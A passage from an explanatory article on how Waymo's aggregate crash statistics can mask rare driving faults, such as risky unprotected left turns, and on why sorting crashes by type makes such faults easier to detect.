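Infobae also reports that Phil Koopman, the safety researcher who worked on the physics of RSS, argues that company-wide safety figures can play down rare failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's comparison counts only crashes in which its own car hits something or is hit. This matches how police records count vehicles, but it leaves out crashes such as the one near the Golden Gate Bridge, in which two other vehicles collided beside a stopped Waymo. It also leaves out delays to ambulances.

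A crash that does count may reveal little about how the automated car was driving. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes how a motorcyclist died in September 2025 after running into the back of a Waymo, falling into the road and being hit by another car. To decide whether the Waymo had contributed, an investigator would need to know what it did before the motorcyclist hit it.

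A dangerous habit can also add too few crashes to be noticeable in the total. Suppose Waymo's cars make one unprotected left turn every five miles, and a software update causes one extra injury crash per million of these turns. Over 50 million miles, that adds ten crashes to the about 34 that Waymo would normally expect. Chance alone often produces totals anywhere from 23 to 45, so a total of 44 would not be clear evidence of a problem.

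Sorting crashes by type makes such a fault easier to find. In all their driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. That is about three every 50 million miles, so ten more over that distance would be obvious. Waymo could then identify left turns as a problem, but only after people had been hurt.

Even then, the crash record would not show which of the ten million turns had been dangerous. In the earlier left-turn example, a driver who turned after the oncoming car had slowed only once had a 3.3% risk of crashing. About 29 in 30 such turns end safely, and a crash record does not distinguish them from turns across an empty road.
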